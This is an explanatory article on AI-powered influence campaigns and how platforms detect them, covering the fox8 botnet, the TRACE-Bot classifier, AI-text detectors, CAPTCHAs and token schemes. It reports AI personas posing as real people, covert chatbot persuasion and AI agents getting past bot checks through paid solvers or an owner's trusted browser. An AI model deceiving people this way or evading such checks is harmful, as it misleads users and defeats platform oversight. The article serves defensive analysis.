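Accounts in older campaigns were easy to connect because operators copied messages, which took far less work than rewriting them a hundred times. Language models remove most of that difference. In the forum example, the operator could have A, B and C post the same story from different news sites, in different words and at different hours. If each pair of these accounts then had only two links in common, it would be hidden among the about 810,000 pairs that share at least two by chance.

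Operators are already considering how to hide coordination. The June threat report describes a second Chinese campaign whose operators posed as ordinary Americans to complain that data centres raised electricity bills. OpenAI believes they worked for a private company with provincial government clients. They gave ChatGPT a work report about Facebook that recommended using believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and managing each account separately so that the platform would not notice coordination. OpenAI found little sign that real people engaged with the posts. Keeping accounts separate makes them harder to connect, but it also limits how much they can promote each other.

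Defenders can respond by comparing the opinions that accounts push, which are harder to vary than links. Schroeder and colleagues suggest watching for groups of accounts whose narratives gradually converge. But real people share opinions too. Two accounts that oppose the same tax may have nothing else in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a connection than posting the same unusual link twenty times. Comparing meaning rather than wording catches operators who are more careful, but it also flags more people who simply agree.

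Real campaigns suffer most when platforms mistake people for fake accounts. When a trade union asks its members to contact their representatives, thousands of accounts may post nearly the same sentence within an hour, including some that people opened for the purpose. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots activity often comes in such bursts, and expect attackers to train swarms of AI agents to imitate its statistical patterns. A platform that suspends the union's members silences a legitimate protest, and the union's opponents have an incentive to report them as bots. Human review reduces this risk, but it takes time and requires reviewers to look at the political activity of people who have done nothing wrong.

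### The defences that Schroeder and colleagues propose

Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, so they aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to detect, not to stop them altogether. They want platforms to search live traffic continuously for coordination, under public audit. They also propose that ad markets and app stores drop platforms that don't comply, because platforms profit from the activity that fake accounts generate, but they warn that governments could misuse such rules to punish platforms selectively. Platforms would have to disclose promptly when they flag an account and give its owner a way to contest the decision.

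Users could also choose to switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from accounts that look like part of a swarm. Scoring posts on the user's own device would protect privacy. If the shields learn from user reports, though, a swarm can file false reports against its opponents. Openly labelled AI agents could also be sent into a conversation to counter a manipulation campaign. Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most perilous measure, since a government could use the same agents against dissent.

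The paper describes stronger proof of who is behind an account as one of the most promising ways to make attacks more difficult and expensive. Its suggestions include passkeys (cryptographic login keys on a user's device), small subscription fees, and letting verified users post anonymously. Periodic checks would make it harder to keep using a hijacked account. But millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks create privacy risks, and rules that require real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The paper also calls for an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of researchers and other organisations that would pool evidence across platforms. This would help counter the bias in company threat reports if platforms shared enough data.

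### Whether such campaigns change opinions

Evidence that influence campaigns exist is much stronger than evidence that they change minds. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still in question.

The best-known campaign before language models is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter around the 2016 US election. In a study cited by Schroeder and colleagues, Eady and co-authors detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content. Schroeder and colleagues respond that this does not rule out that the agency spread distrust, which was another of its aims, and that relying on human staff limited its speed and its ability to experiment. AI can ease those limits, but it is less clear that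 it helps posts reach people who would not otherwise see them. The ratings of 1 and 2 for recent comment campaigns suggest that reaching an audience is still the harder problem.

Persuading people without their knowledge also seems difficult. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Opinions moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points. The models were clearly able to persuade, so the covert effect was probably weak mainly because people received little sustained argument when the chatbot had to wait for an opening.

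If a network reached 1% of voters and moved their average opinion by 1 point, the average across all voters would move by 0.01 points, which could hardly decide an election unless it were extraordinarily close. A campaign that held open, extended arguments with many voters could have a larger effect. The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview had an unusual advantage because people there had asked for arguments against their views.

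The experiment tested one chatbot in private conversations, not a crowd of apparent neighbours who all seem to agree, which is the mechanism Schroeder and colleagues fear most. It therefore does not show whether swarms would work. Their forecast of false consensus is plausible, but neither the 2016 evidence nor the covert chatbot study measures its effect when AI personas can hold a conversation.

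These campaigns can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. The MEK-linked operators collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, political alignment and arrest history. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. Anthropic believes the activist's contacts did not know AI was involved when they discussed politics with his cloned account.

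## The fox8 botnet and the classifiers trained to find such accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic can read what their customers type into a chatbot, but outside researchers have to work from what accounts post. In 2023, some accounts on Twitter (now X) were easy to identify because they posted ChatGPT's refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, linked 1,140 of these accounts to what seems to be a single network, which they named fox8 after one of the websites it promoted. The bots were crude by current standards, but researchers still test new detectors on them.

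### How the network gave itself away

When a user asked for something forbidden, ChatGPT replied with a stock refusal that described it as an AI language model. Operators who posted the model's output without reading it sometimes posted these refusals. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023, and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of the accounts probably belonged to people, since the researchers judged that 76 in a sample of 100 were humans sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, and 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts linked to at least one of them.

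The three websites posed as news outlets, copied articles from real ones and urged visitors to install suspicious software. They were registered within two days in February 2023. The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and on average they had 74 followers and about 150 tweets. They posted selfies taken from other people's pages, and mixed original posts (26%) with replies (36%) and reposts (38%). The network looked much less natural. Each account followed about 13 others in the group, with so little variation that Yang and Menczer concluded someone had engineered the links. Fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as the other accounts in the search results were.

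This method only catches bots run by careless operators. A filter that discards any output containing the telltale phrase would have hidden the whole network, and any fox8 account that never posted a refusal is missing from the 1,140. Yang and Menczer expected later operators to add such filters or switch to models that don't refuse, and called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg". The tweets it finds are also a skewed sample of what the bots wrote. About 81% of the 1,205 self-revealing tweets were refusals to produce harmful content, but harmful requests are the most likely to trigger a refusal, so most of the network's posts may have been harmless.

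The detection tools of 2023 did badly on these accounts. Botometer, a widely used classifier that used more than 1,000 features of an account, rated nearly all of them as human. Yang and Menczer then ran each account's tweets through OpenAI's text detector and averaged the scores. The best cut-off separated bots from people fairly well on their data, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets, and both "Thank you" and "amen" scored above the cut-off. OpenAI later withdrew the detector.

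### How account classifiers work

Developers train a classifier on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. Software describes each account as a list of numbers, called features, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its guesses match the labels as closely as possible. The developers hope it will then classify unfamiliar accounts correctly.

Ferrara traces how the features and models changed. The earliest systems used hand-written rules about posting rates or follower counts. Machine learning replaced these with models such as decision trees, which learn rules from the examples. A tree might learn that an account that follows 2,000 others, has 10 followers and posts every 30 minutes is usually a bot. A random forest trains many such trees on different parts of the data and uses the majority result. Neural networks could later learn from the raw sequence of posts,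 so researchers no longer had to decide in advance which patterns mattered.

Graph neural networks also use the links between accounts. The model first computes a description of each account separately, then combines it with the descriptions of connected accounts. After two rounds, an account's description also reflects the friends of its friends. An account with a convincing profile can then look suspicious because its neighbours are bots, but so can a real person whom many bots follow.

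The newest classifiers also use language models, which turn a biography or a set of posts into numbers that reflect meaning and style. The classifiers can then detect similarities that a list of suspicious keywords would miss.

These classifiers can learn only the differences present in their training examples. Botometer's training data predated ChatGPT, which largely explains why it missed fox8. Labelled examples of bots that use language models are still scarce, because someone must first confirm that the accounts are bots. Yang and Menczer released their accounts as a dataset called Fox8-23, with 1,140 bots and 1,140 humans. They took the humans from four older collections, whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT, to keep AI text out of the human half.

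### TRACE-Bot

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, describe a classifier built for bots that use language models. It combines an account's profile, its pattern of activity and the style of its posts, in five steps:

1. Collect the profile, including the name, biography, creation date, follower counts and privacy settings.
2. Label each post as original (O), a repost (R) or a reply (P), and write the letters in the order in which the posts appeared.
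3. Compress the string of letters and record how short it becomes.
4. Score every post with two AI-text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, and summarise the scores for the whole account: the average, the spread, the highest, the lowest and the share above a cut-off.
5. Feed the profile text to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and the numerical features to a small neural network. Join the two outputs and pass them to a final network, which estimates the probability that the account is a bot.

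Compression measures regularity because a compression program saves space by replacing repeated passages with an instruction to copy an earlier one. TRACE-Bot uses zlib, a common compression library, which replaces only repeats of three characters or more. Take two accounts with 12 posts each:

- Account A: ORPORPORPORP
- Account B: OPPRORRPOOPR

Account A repeats one pattern, so zlib stores the first few letters and a single instruction to keep copying from three places back. In Account B no run of three letters occurs twice, so zlib stores all 12 letters. A compresses to 13 bytes and B to 20. Both are longer than the original 12 bytes because zlib adds fixed overhead, which makes the measure fairly uninformative for accounts with few posts.

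With 200 posts the difference is much clearer. If A continues its pattern, its string compresses to 14 bytes. If B chooses at random among three equally likely types of post, each post carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, so no method can compress such strings to fewer than about 40 bytes on average. Wang and colleagues divide the compressed size by the original size, which gives

$$\frac{14}{200}=0.07 \text{ for A, and at least } \frac{40}{200}=0.20 \text{ for B.}$$

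They write that repetitive accounts get higher ratios, but under their definition these accounts get lower ones. This error shouldn't affect the classifier, which learns from the data whether a high or low ratio indicates a bot.

An operator could avoid such an obvious pattern by choosing each type of post at random. People also post in patterns. Someone who only replies produces an unbroken string of Ps, which compresses even better than Account A's string, and a news editor who mostly reposts colleagues would look similar.

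### What the 98% accuracy rests on

TRACE-Bot classified 98.46% of accounts correctly on Fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24, a dataset whose 1,906 bots come from a simulation. Wang and colleagues also tested how well the classifier did with only part of its information:

| What the classifier could use | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| The profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
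| The sequence of post types only | 88.16% | 55.00% |
| The text detectors' scores only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

The profile alone did as well as the full system on one dataset and better on the other. The compressed sequences were somewhat useful on Fox8-23, but did little better than chance on BotSim-24. So the parts designed for AI-driven bots contributed very little to the main result.

The bot and human profiles in Fox8-23 differ for reasons unrelated to AI. The bots came from a single operator who liked cryptocurrency, and researchers had collected the human accounts years earlier for other studies. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising crypto slogans, or by distinguishing Twitter profiles from 2017 from those from 2023. Wang and colleagues illustrate their system with a bot called "BTC Hope", which filled its biography with cryptocurrency hashtags. They don't report a test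 on a second real botnet, which would show whether the classifier had learned anything more general.

The test sets were also small. The Fox8-23 test set was one fifth of the dataset, or 456 accounts. The published scores imply that TRACE-Bot missed 3 of 228 bots and wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people. Its lead over the best competing system was two accounts.

Bots made up at least half of each test set. On a platform where they are a small minority, real people would make up a much larger share of flagged accounts, as in the earlier example. Wang and colleagues varied the mix of accounts in the training data, but never included more than three people for each bot. They acknowledge that they tested only English-language Twitter accounts and that the system may not adapt well to other platforms.

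Other evidence suggests that good scores often don't transfer to new data. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* reports results as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One text detector reached 0.999 on the kind of data it was trained on but 0.620 on individual Fox8-23 posts, and another fell from 0.974 to 0.582. The study's own detectors did better, but according to the paper, even good results on Fox8-23 may not carry over to today's bots, because the fox8 accounts were old and revealed themselves to be bots.

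### Bots with human-like networks

Graph-based classifiers have had an advantage because links between accounts are hard to fake. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that advantage shrinks by simulating 1,000 bots with humanlike follower links and interactions. They combined these bots with 1,000 real accounts from an older Twitter dataset, then ran detectors trained on a different Twitter dataset.

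Three advanced graph-based detectors classified 86% to 88% of accounts correctly when the bots' links and interactions were not human-like, but 70% to 74% when they were. A text-only detector scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Giving the bots a larger language model lowered most of these figures slightly.

These results show that a graph-based detector can fail on a kind of network it wasn't trained on, but not that such networks are undetectable. Retraining the detectors on the new bots might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but Bu and colleagues didn't do this. The simulated bots also never interacted with the real accounts, so the study didn't test whether real people would follow them back. A search for coordinated behaviour might still link the bots through their posts.

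### What AI-text detectors measure

TRACE-Bot uses text detectors as one source of evidence among several, but many moderators and researchers use them alone. These detectors estimate whether a model wrote a passage, not whether a real person is behind the account.

GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT both run a text through a language model to measure how predictable it is. GLTR measures how high each word ranks among the model's predictions for that position. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the text with that of alternatives the model might have generated. Human writers choose unexpected words more often than models do, so both tools treat unusually predictable text as a sign of machine writing.

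Pangram's detector instead learns from labelled examples of human and AI writing. The word "delve", for example, was nearly 15 times as common in Pangram's AI texts as in its human ones (Pangram, 2025). People use the word too, so the detector has to take context into account.

General-purpose models can now do the same job without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones. Of 9,687 English texts known to be human-written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One co-author works for Pangram, but Gemini's result makes it unlikely that this alone explains the low error rates. The rates also fit the company's own figures. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false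 positive rate of 0.0041% and a false negative rate of 0.34%.

Detection on long, clean texts is therefore very good. But in the older tests on fox8, GPTZero scored nearly every account's tweets close to zero, so a judgement made about detectors in 2023 may no longer hold.

Cost is another limit for volunteer communities. Pangram charges $0.05 per 100 words, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). At that price, checking the about 7,000 daily comments on the forum in the Zurich experiment would cost $350 a day if they averaged 100 words. Desai and colleagues calculate that Pangram costs $376 per 1,000 documents, compared with $27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

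### Short comments

The documents in that large test averaged 751 words, which is far longer than most comments. Short texts are harder because a detector has fewer words to average over. If each word gave an independent clue, the spread of scores among human texts would be

$$\sigma_n=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of words and σ the spread for single words. Scores for 25-word comments would then vary four times as much as scores for 400-word essays.

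As an invented example, suppose AI text scores 1 point higher than human text on average, with σ = 5 per word, and a moderator sets the cut-off for each text length so that it flags 1% of human texts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the detector catches about 95% of AI texts at 400 words, 37% at 100 words and 9% at 25 words. Using the cut-off chosen for essays on short texts would catch more of the AI ones, but it would also flag far more than 1% of the human ones.

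Real detectors show both problems. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested several on texts cut to 50 words, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of human writing. Fast-DetectGPT caught 32% of the short AI texts, down from 72% of longer ones, and still flagged only 1% of the human texts. RADAR caught 74% of the short AI texts, up from 24% of longer ones, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Binoculars' results stayed stable.

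Pangram requires at least 50 words to classify a text, though it may do well on shorter ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of four detectors, found that Pangram's error rates stayed near zero on passages of 50 words or fewer. The evidence for ordinary comments is weaker. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that Pangram works best on complete sentences totalling more than 100 words, and many online posts don't meet that condition.

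Detection also depends on which model wrote the text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) describes GPT-4o as the only language model whose writing Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect in Reddit comments. An operator can choose any model, so TRACE-Bot's text scores may be unreliable.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) proposes letting a detector return "not enough text" when a passage is too short to judge at an acceptable false positive rate. This protects real people, but the detector would never classify a bot that keeps its comments short.

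Moderators can judge an account more accurately by using many of its posts at once. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, the best detector for accounts had an AUC of 0.720 on single Fox8-23 posts and 0.989 when it averaged the scores of all an account's posts. Twenty posts were enough for about 0.97. Fast-DetectGPT improved much less, from 0.543 to 0.672. This approach delays detection, because a new persona can post 20 times before the detector has enough posts to judge it reliably.

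Averaging reduces only errors that vary from post to post. If a detector misclassifies someone's normal style, it will misclassify most of their posts in the same way, and adding more posts will make the detector more confident in the wrong answer.

### Non-native writers and people who use AI for help

People writing in a second language are the best-known victims of this kind of error. They tend to use common words and familiar constructions, so a detector that measures predictability can mistake their writing for a machine's. *How Short Is Too Short?* treats the problem as established and suggests that short passages may make it worse.

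Detectors now differ widely in how often they mistake non-native English for AI writing. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on non-native English, about three times the 0.01% it then claimed for writing in general, though it doesn't consider the difference significant. On one set of longer texts, it flagged 0.02% of the texts by non-native writers, while Turnitin, a detector that many universities use, flagged 1.4%. Turnitin's rate for native writers was 1.3%, so in that comparison the choice of detector mattered far more than the writer's first language. These are a vendor's figures, and they are weak evidence of how the detectors perform on ten-word forum replies.

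Autistic writers may face a similar risk. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a test on about 33,000 Reddit posts, all cut to 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of posts by people who were probably autistic, against 1.2% of posts from Reddit in general. The gap is small for a single post, but it adds up for someone who writes every day.

People who use AI to edit their own writing are harder to classify because detectors and researchers use different definitions of AI writing. Desai and colleagues describe benchmarks that label a human text as AI prose once a model has edited it, however lightly. In the lightest version of one benchmark, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the changes pass a certain threshold. If a member asks a chatbot to correct their spelling, their post could therefore count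 as "human" under one definition and "AI" under the other, even when both are applied correctly.

Some detectors offer a "mixed" label for such cases, but it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" counted as AI use, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers included its less confident verdicts. A forum that bans all AI assistance would need to act on these labels, while a forum that only removes invented people could ignore them but might miss personas whose operators edit the text by hand.

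*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* warns against using its detectors to ban accounts automatically and calls for human review before any punishment. A reviewer can look at an account's history and ask its owner for an explanation, though the owner may have no way to prove they wrote a comment themselves.

Checking text with a general-purpose model also creates a privacy risk. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by very active Reddit users. Without web access or a list of candidates, it named the correct username for 69% of them. It seems to recognise people whose writing it saw during training. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, identified none of the accounts that were new to the forum. A moderator who asks such a model whether a person wrote a comment could often learn, with one more question, which long-standing member wrote it under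 a second name.

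## CAPTCHAs and browser checks against AI agents

A *CAPTCHA* is a test on a web page that should be easy for people and hard for software. Text detectors can't judge an account until it has posted something, but a CAPTCHA works earlier, when a visitor registers, logs in or submits a form. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic. A person who wants one account solves one puzzle, but a spammer who wants ten thousand must get ten thousand solved.

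### From distorted letters to invisible scores

The earliest CAPTCHAs showed warped letters for the visitor to type. In 2014 Google reported that its own software could read the hardest of them correctly 99.8% of the time, far more reliably than people. Websites switched to picture tasks, such as picking out every traffic light or dragging an object into place. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich solved every image grid they were given by Google's reCAPTCHA v2, in about as many rounds as people needed.

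Less familiar puzzles stayed hard for AI longer, and the evidence on them is mixed. *AI도 '인간 인증' 통과…이제 사람은 어떻게 증명할까* (심, 2026), an article for the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a 2025 system that solved 60.7% of 2,600 visual puzzles of 26 kinds. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs, with tasks such as drawing a circle and parking a car, though no website uses the game for security. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), published the same month, quotes an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful Claude models trying to find the shape that didn't match the others and going over the same images so many times that the puzzle expired.

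Many websites now score visitors in the background instead of relying on puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor nothing and gives each session a score from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person), based on the browser and the visitor's behavior. The website chooses a cut-off, by default 0.5, and decides what happens to visitors who score below it. New Zealand government guidance suggests asking them to confirm an email address or complete a second login step. Cloudflare's Turnstile mainly tests whether the browser is what it appears to be. hCaptcha can also work silently and show a puzzle only when the result is uncertain.

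Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, checked the home pages of about 350,000 popular sites for these products and found at least one on 35,786. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of those sites, reCAPTCHA v2 for 25%, Turnstile for 5% and hCaptcha for 3%. Actual use is higher, because most sites put such checks on their sign-up and login pages.

### Tests against AI agents

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five bot checks that run in the background, including the company's own product, Proof of Human. The bots were split equally among simple scripts, tools that take over a person's browser, and AI agents. They did five tasks, including filling in sign-up forms and writing product reviews, over 150 sessions per check. Proof of Human caught the most bots, about 87%, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha. Turnstile and FingerprintJS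 Pro caught the fewest, and the lowest rate was 33%.

These rates combine all three kinds of bot, so they don't show how well each check caught AI agents. In one example, reCAPTCHA v3 didn't flag ChatGPT's agent when it filled in the sign-up form. hCaptcha's rate is probably too high, because Roundtable counted a session as caught whenever a puzzle appeared and the agent didn't solve it, and many agents refuse to try.

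Roundtable attributes the differences to behavioural analysis. The three leading products analyse the visitor's device and how the visitor types and clicks. AI agents often react more evenly and click more precisely than people do. The other two products rely mainly on device and network details, which can look normal when an agent uses a real browser.

Ousat and colleagues at Florida International University, who don't sell a bot check, found that reCAPTCHA v3's scores instead depended on the history of the Google account, and had little to do with whether a person or a program was using the browser. They set up their own websites and sent AI agents to log in. The agents scored about 0.1 in a fresh browser, in a private window and with a new Google account, but between 0.7 and 1.0 when the browser belonged to a Google account with a long history of ordinary use. Changing the agent's language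 model didn't affect whether it passed. An agent working in its owner's everyday browser would therefore look like its owner to reCAPTCHA v3.

Turnstile reacted to other properties, mainly how the software controlled the browser, and let several agents through without any account. Success on puzzles depended on whether an agent had a built-in solver. Agents without one often found the puzzle but couldn't finish it, and the agents couldn't solve some of hCaptcha's puzzles at all. *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of agents on CAPTCHAs, also found that results varied widely between types of puzzle, according to PulseAugur's *New benchmark tests AI agents' ability to bypass CAPTCHAs*.

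An operator whose agent can't solve a CAPTCHA can pay a solving service to do it. Ousat and colleagues tested seven commercial services, some of which probably employ people. All seven passed every one of their 100 reCAPTCHA v2 trials, and the six that offered Turnstile passed all of their Turnstile trials too. Their average success rate against reCAPTCHA v3 was only 23%, because a solution produced on someone else's computer carries little of the history that v3 relies on for its score. When a paid worker solves a CAPTCHA for a bot, the test correctly detects a human, but that person has no other connection to the account.

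The services charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 solutions. At the highest price, an operator who posted 15 comments a day, as the Zurich researchers did, would pay less than 8 cents a day to have a puzzle solved for each one. Puzzles could still deter someone who needs millions of attempts to make a profit, but political campaigns and fake forum members need far fewer attempts than people who test stolen passwords. hCaptcha reports that its checks regularly cut total attack volume by 70–90% in 2026. The figure comes from the vendor, but it is believable for bulk attacks and consistent with the finding that a patient operator can get through.

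Vendors' benchmarks also tend to leave out people who are wrongly blocked, even though a product that rejected every visitor would catch 100% of bots. Roundtable acknowledges that its benchmark didn't measure false positives and used ordinary bots in their default settings. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) raises the same problem about a test by Resemble AI, whose product supposedly flagged at least 98.8% of disguised agents while six competing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. Resemble AI gave neither a sample size nor an error rate for humans, so its figures are very weak evidence.

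### What the checks cost people

In 2021 Cloudflare, which was looking for a replacement for CAPTCHAs, estimated that people took 32 seconds on average to solve one. If r/changemyview required a CAPTCHA for each of its roughly 7,000 daily comments, its members would spend a total of about 62 hours a day solving them.

Blind people can't solve picture puzzles. Google's *Accessibility* page says reCAPTCHA works with the major screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, and offers an audio challenge in place of the images. Friendly Captcha's *reCAPTCHA Accessibility* counts eight steps in the audio challenge and claims that behaviour scoring treats assistive software as suspicious and sends its users back to the image grid. Friendly Captcha sells a competing product, and its claim about scoring needs an independent test, but the risk is real because people who use a keyboard or a screen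 reader don't move a mouse the way others do. Audio puzzles don't help people who are both deaf and blind, and they don't stop many bots, since ordinary speech recognition can solve them. Puzzles based on language or logic exclude other people, such as those with reading difficulties or limited English.

Google has added a check that asks people to make hand gestures in front of a webcam. According to Google's *Hand gesture verification*, the software extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand, deletes the video afterwards and never links it to an identity. People who can't make the gestures can still use the visual and audio challenges, according to Help Net Security's *Forget traffic lights, Google's reCAPTCHA may ask for hand gestures*.

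Invisible checks take visitors no time, but they require more data. A score based on an account's past works only if someone keeps a record of it. People who clear their cookies, use private windows or avoid Google accounts have less of a record. The Florida researchers recorded low scores for agents in such browsers, which suggests that privacy-conscious visitors may look suspicious too, though the researchers didn't test real people in them. Google says that since April 2026 it has processed reCAPTCHA data on behalf of website operators, who control it. Friendly Captcha replies in *Google Cloud Fraud Defense* that Google's public documents don't fully explain which device signals it collects or how long it keeps them.

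*Device attestation* replaces some of this guesswork with a cryptographic statement, backed by the phone's manufacturer or software supplier, that the phone is genuine and nobody has tampered with its system. Google began using phones this way in 2026. heise's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* reports that visitors whose activity looks suspicious, for example because of a risky order, may have to scan a QR code with a phone. An Android phone needs Google Play Services to do this, a package of Google software that independent versions of Android usually leave out.

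Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, objects that companies could use the check to block people who run "de-googled" phones, many of whom chose those phones to avoid tracking. Holwerda (2026), in *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, sees it as another way to bind people to approved versions of Android. Kushnir (2026), writing for a competing CAPTCHA company, compares it with Web Environment Integrity, which Google proposed for checking visitors' devices and withdrew after protests. Google still offers visual and audio challenges to anyone who can't complete the phone check, so it excludes nobody as long as websites keep those alternatives.

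Ousat and colleagues nevertheless recommend attestation, because an attacker can move a trusted account between machines much more easily than a chip inside a phone. Their security argument is sound, but a website that accepts only approved devices lets a few manufacturers decide which devices people can use. A genuine phone also doesn't prove that its owner is writing the posts. If the website keeps an easy puzzle for people without approved devices, bots can solve that instead.

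### Tokens that carry a passed check to other sites

Privacy Pass is a set of standards that lets someone pass a check once and use the result elsewhere. An issuer that has checked a visitor gives the browser some digital tokens, and the browser later presents one to another site instead of solving a puzzle. If the issuer handed out numbered tokens, it could record who received each one and work with the other sites to trace where each person had been. To prevent this, the issuer signs each token without seeing it, a technique called a *blind signature*.

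The usual comparison is with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The visitor seals a slip of paper inside, the issuer signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. The mathematical version uses a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature, and a private key, which only the issuer has. In this toy example, the public key is *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, and the private key is *d* = 7. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

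1. The browser picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. The browser sends 7 to the issuer, which first makes sure that the visitor has passed its check.
3. The issuer signs the 7 by raising it to the power of its private key. 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28, and the issuer sends that back.
4. The browser divides 28 by its blinding number and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on the token 5.
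5. On another site, the browser presents 5 and 14. The site calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. This matches the token, so the issuer must have signed it. The site accepts the token and records it as spent.

The blinding number drops out because raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. For a token *m* and a blinding number *r*,

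$$(m\,r^{e})^{d}\equiv m^{d}\,r^{ed}\equiv m^{d}\,r \pmod n$$

and dividing by *r* leaves *m*ᵈ, the ordinary signature on the token.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the other site saw only 5 and 14, so they can't match the two pairs even if they compare records. The 7 could just as well have come from the token 10 with the blinding number 16, since 10 × 16³ also leaves a remainder of 7. For every token the browser could have chosen, some blinding number would produce 7, so more computing power wouldn't help the issuer. Real keys have more than 600 digits, which stops anyone from working out the private key, and browsers scramble the token before they blind it. Some Privacy Pass tokens use a different calculation for the same purpose.

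Blind signatures still leave some privacy risks. An issuer that secretly used a different key for each visitor could recognise them by their signatures, so browsers need a way to confirm that everyone gets the same key. A token from an issuer with only a few hundred users also reveals to the site that the visitor is one of them.

Apple devices already use a version that combines these tokens with device attestation. According to Cloudflare's *Private Access Tokens*, the manufacturer checks the device without learning the person's network address or which website they want to visit. Cloudflare learns the website but gets no information about the device. Visitors with an approved device see no puzzle.

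A newer plan would rely more on what websites know about their users. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Sites with good reason to think a user is a person would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could show to other sites as evidence that a human is involved. According to Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)*, each website would name the issuers it trusts, and each issuer would set its own criteria. PACT was still not in use at the end of July (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*).

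The technology blog rud.is (2026) warns that PACT could exclude people who use less common browsers or Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from. It also expects operators to collect tokens in bulk from accounts that issuers trust. Issuers could demand approved hardware, but that would bring back the objections to device attestation. The reCAPTCHA v3 findings support the concern about bulk collection, since an agent with access to a long-established account can already pass as its owner.

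A token proves to a forum only that someone passed an issuer's check at some point. If an issuer allows 50 tokens a day, one person can use them to open 50 accounts. The forum can't tell that the tokens came from the same person, because the blinding that prevents tracking also hides repeat visits. It also can't tell whether the person who earned a token gave it to a machine. Personhood credentials are meant to prevent multiple accounts by using zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

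### Agents that sign their requests

Some agents have nothing to hide, such as a shopping assistant or a program that indexes pages for a search engine. They usually give their name in the *user agent*, a line of text sent with every request, but any program can send any name. *Web Bot Auth* is a proposed standard that replaces this claim with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, published the current draft in September. They work at Cloudflare and Google. The procedure has four steps:

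1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
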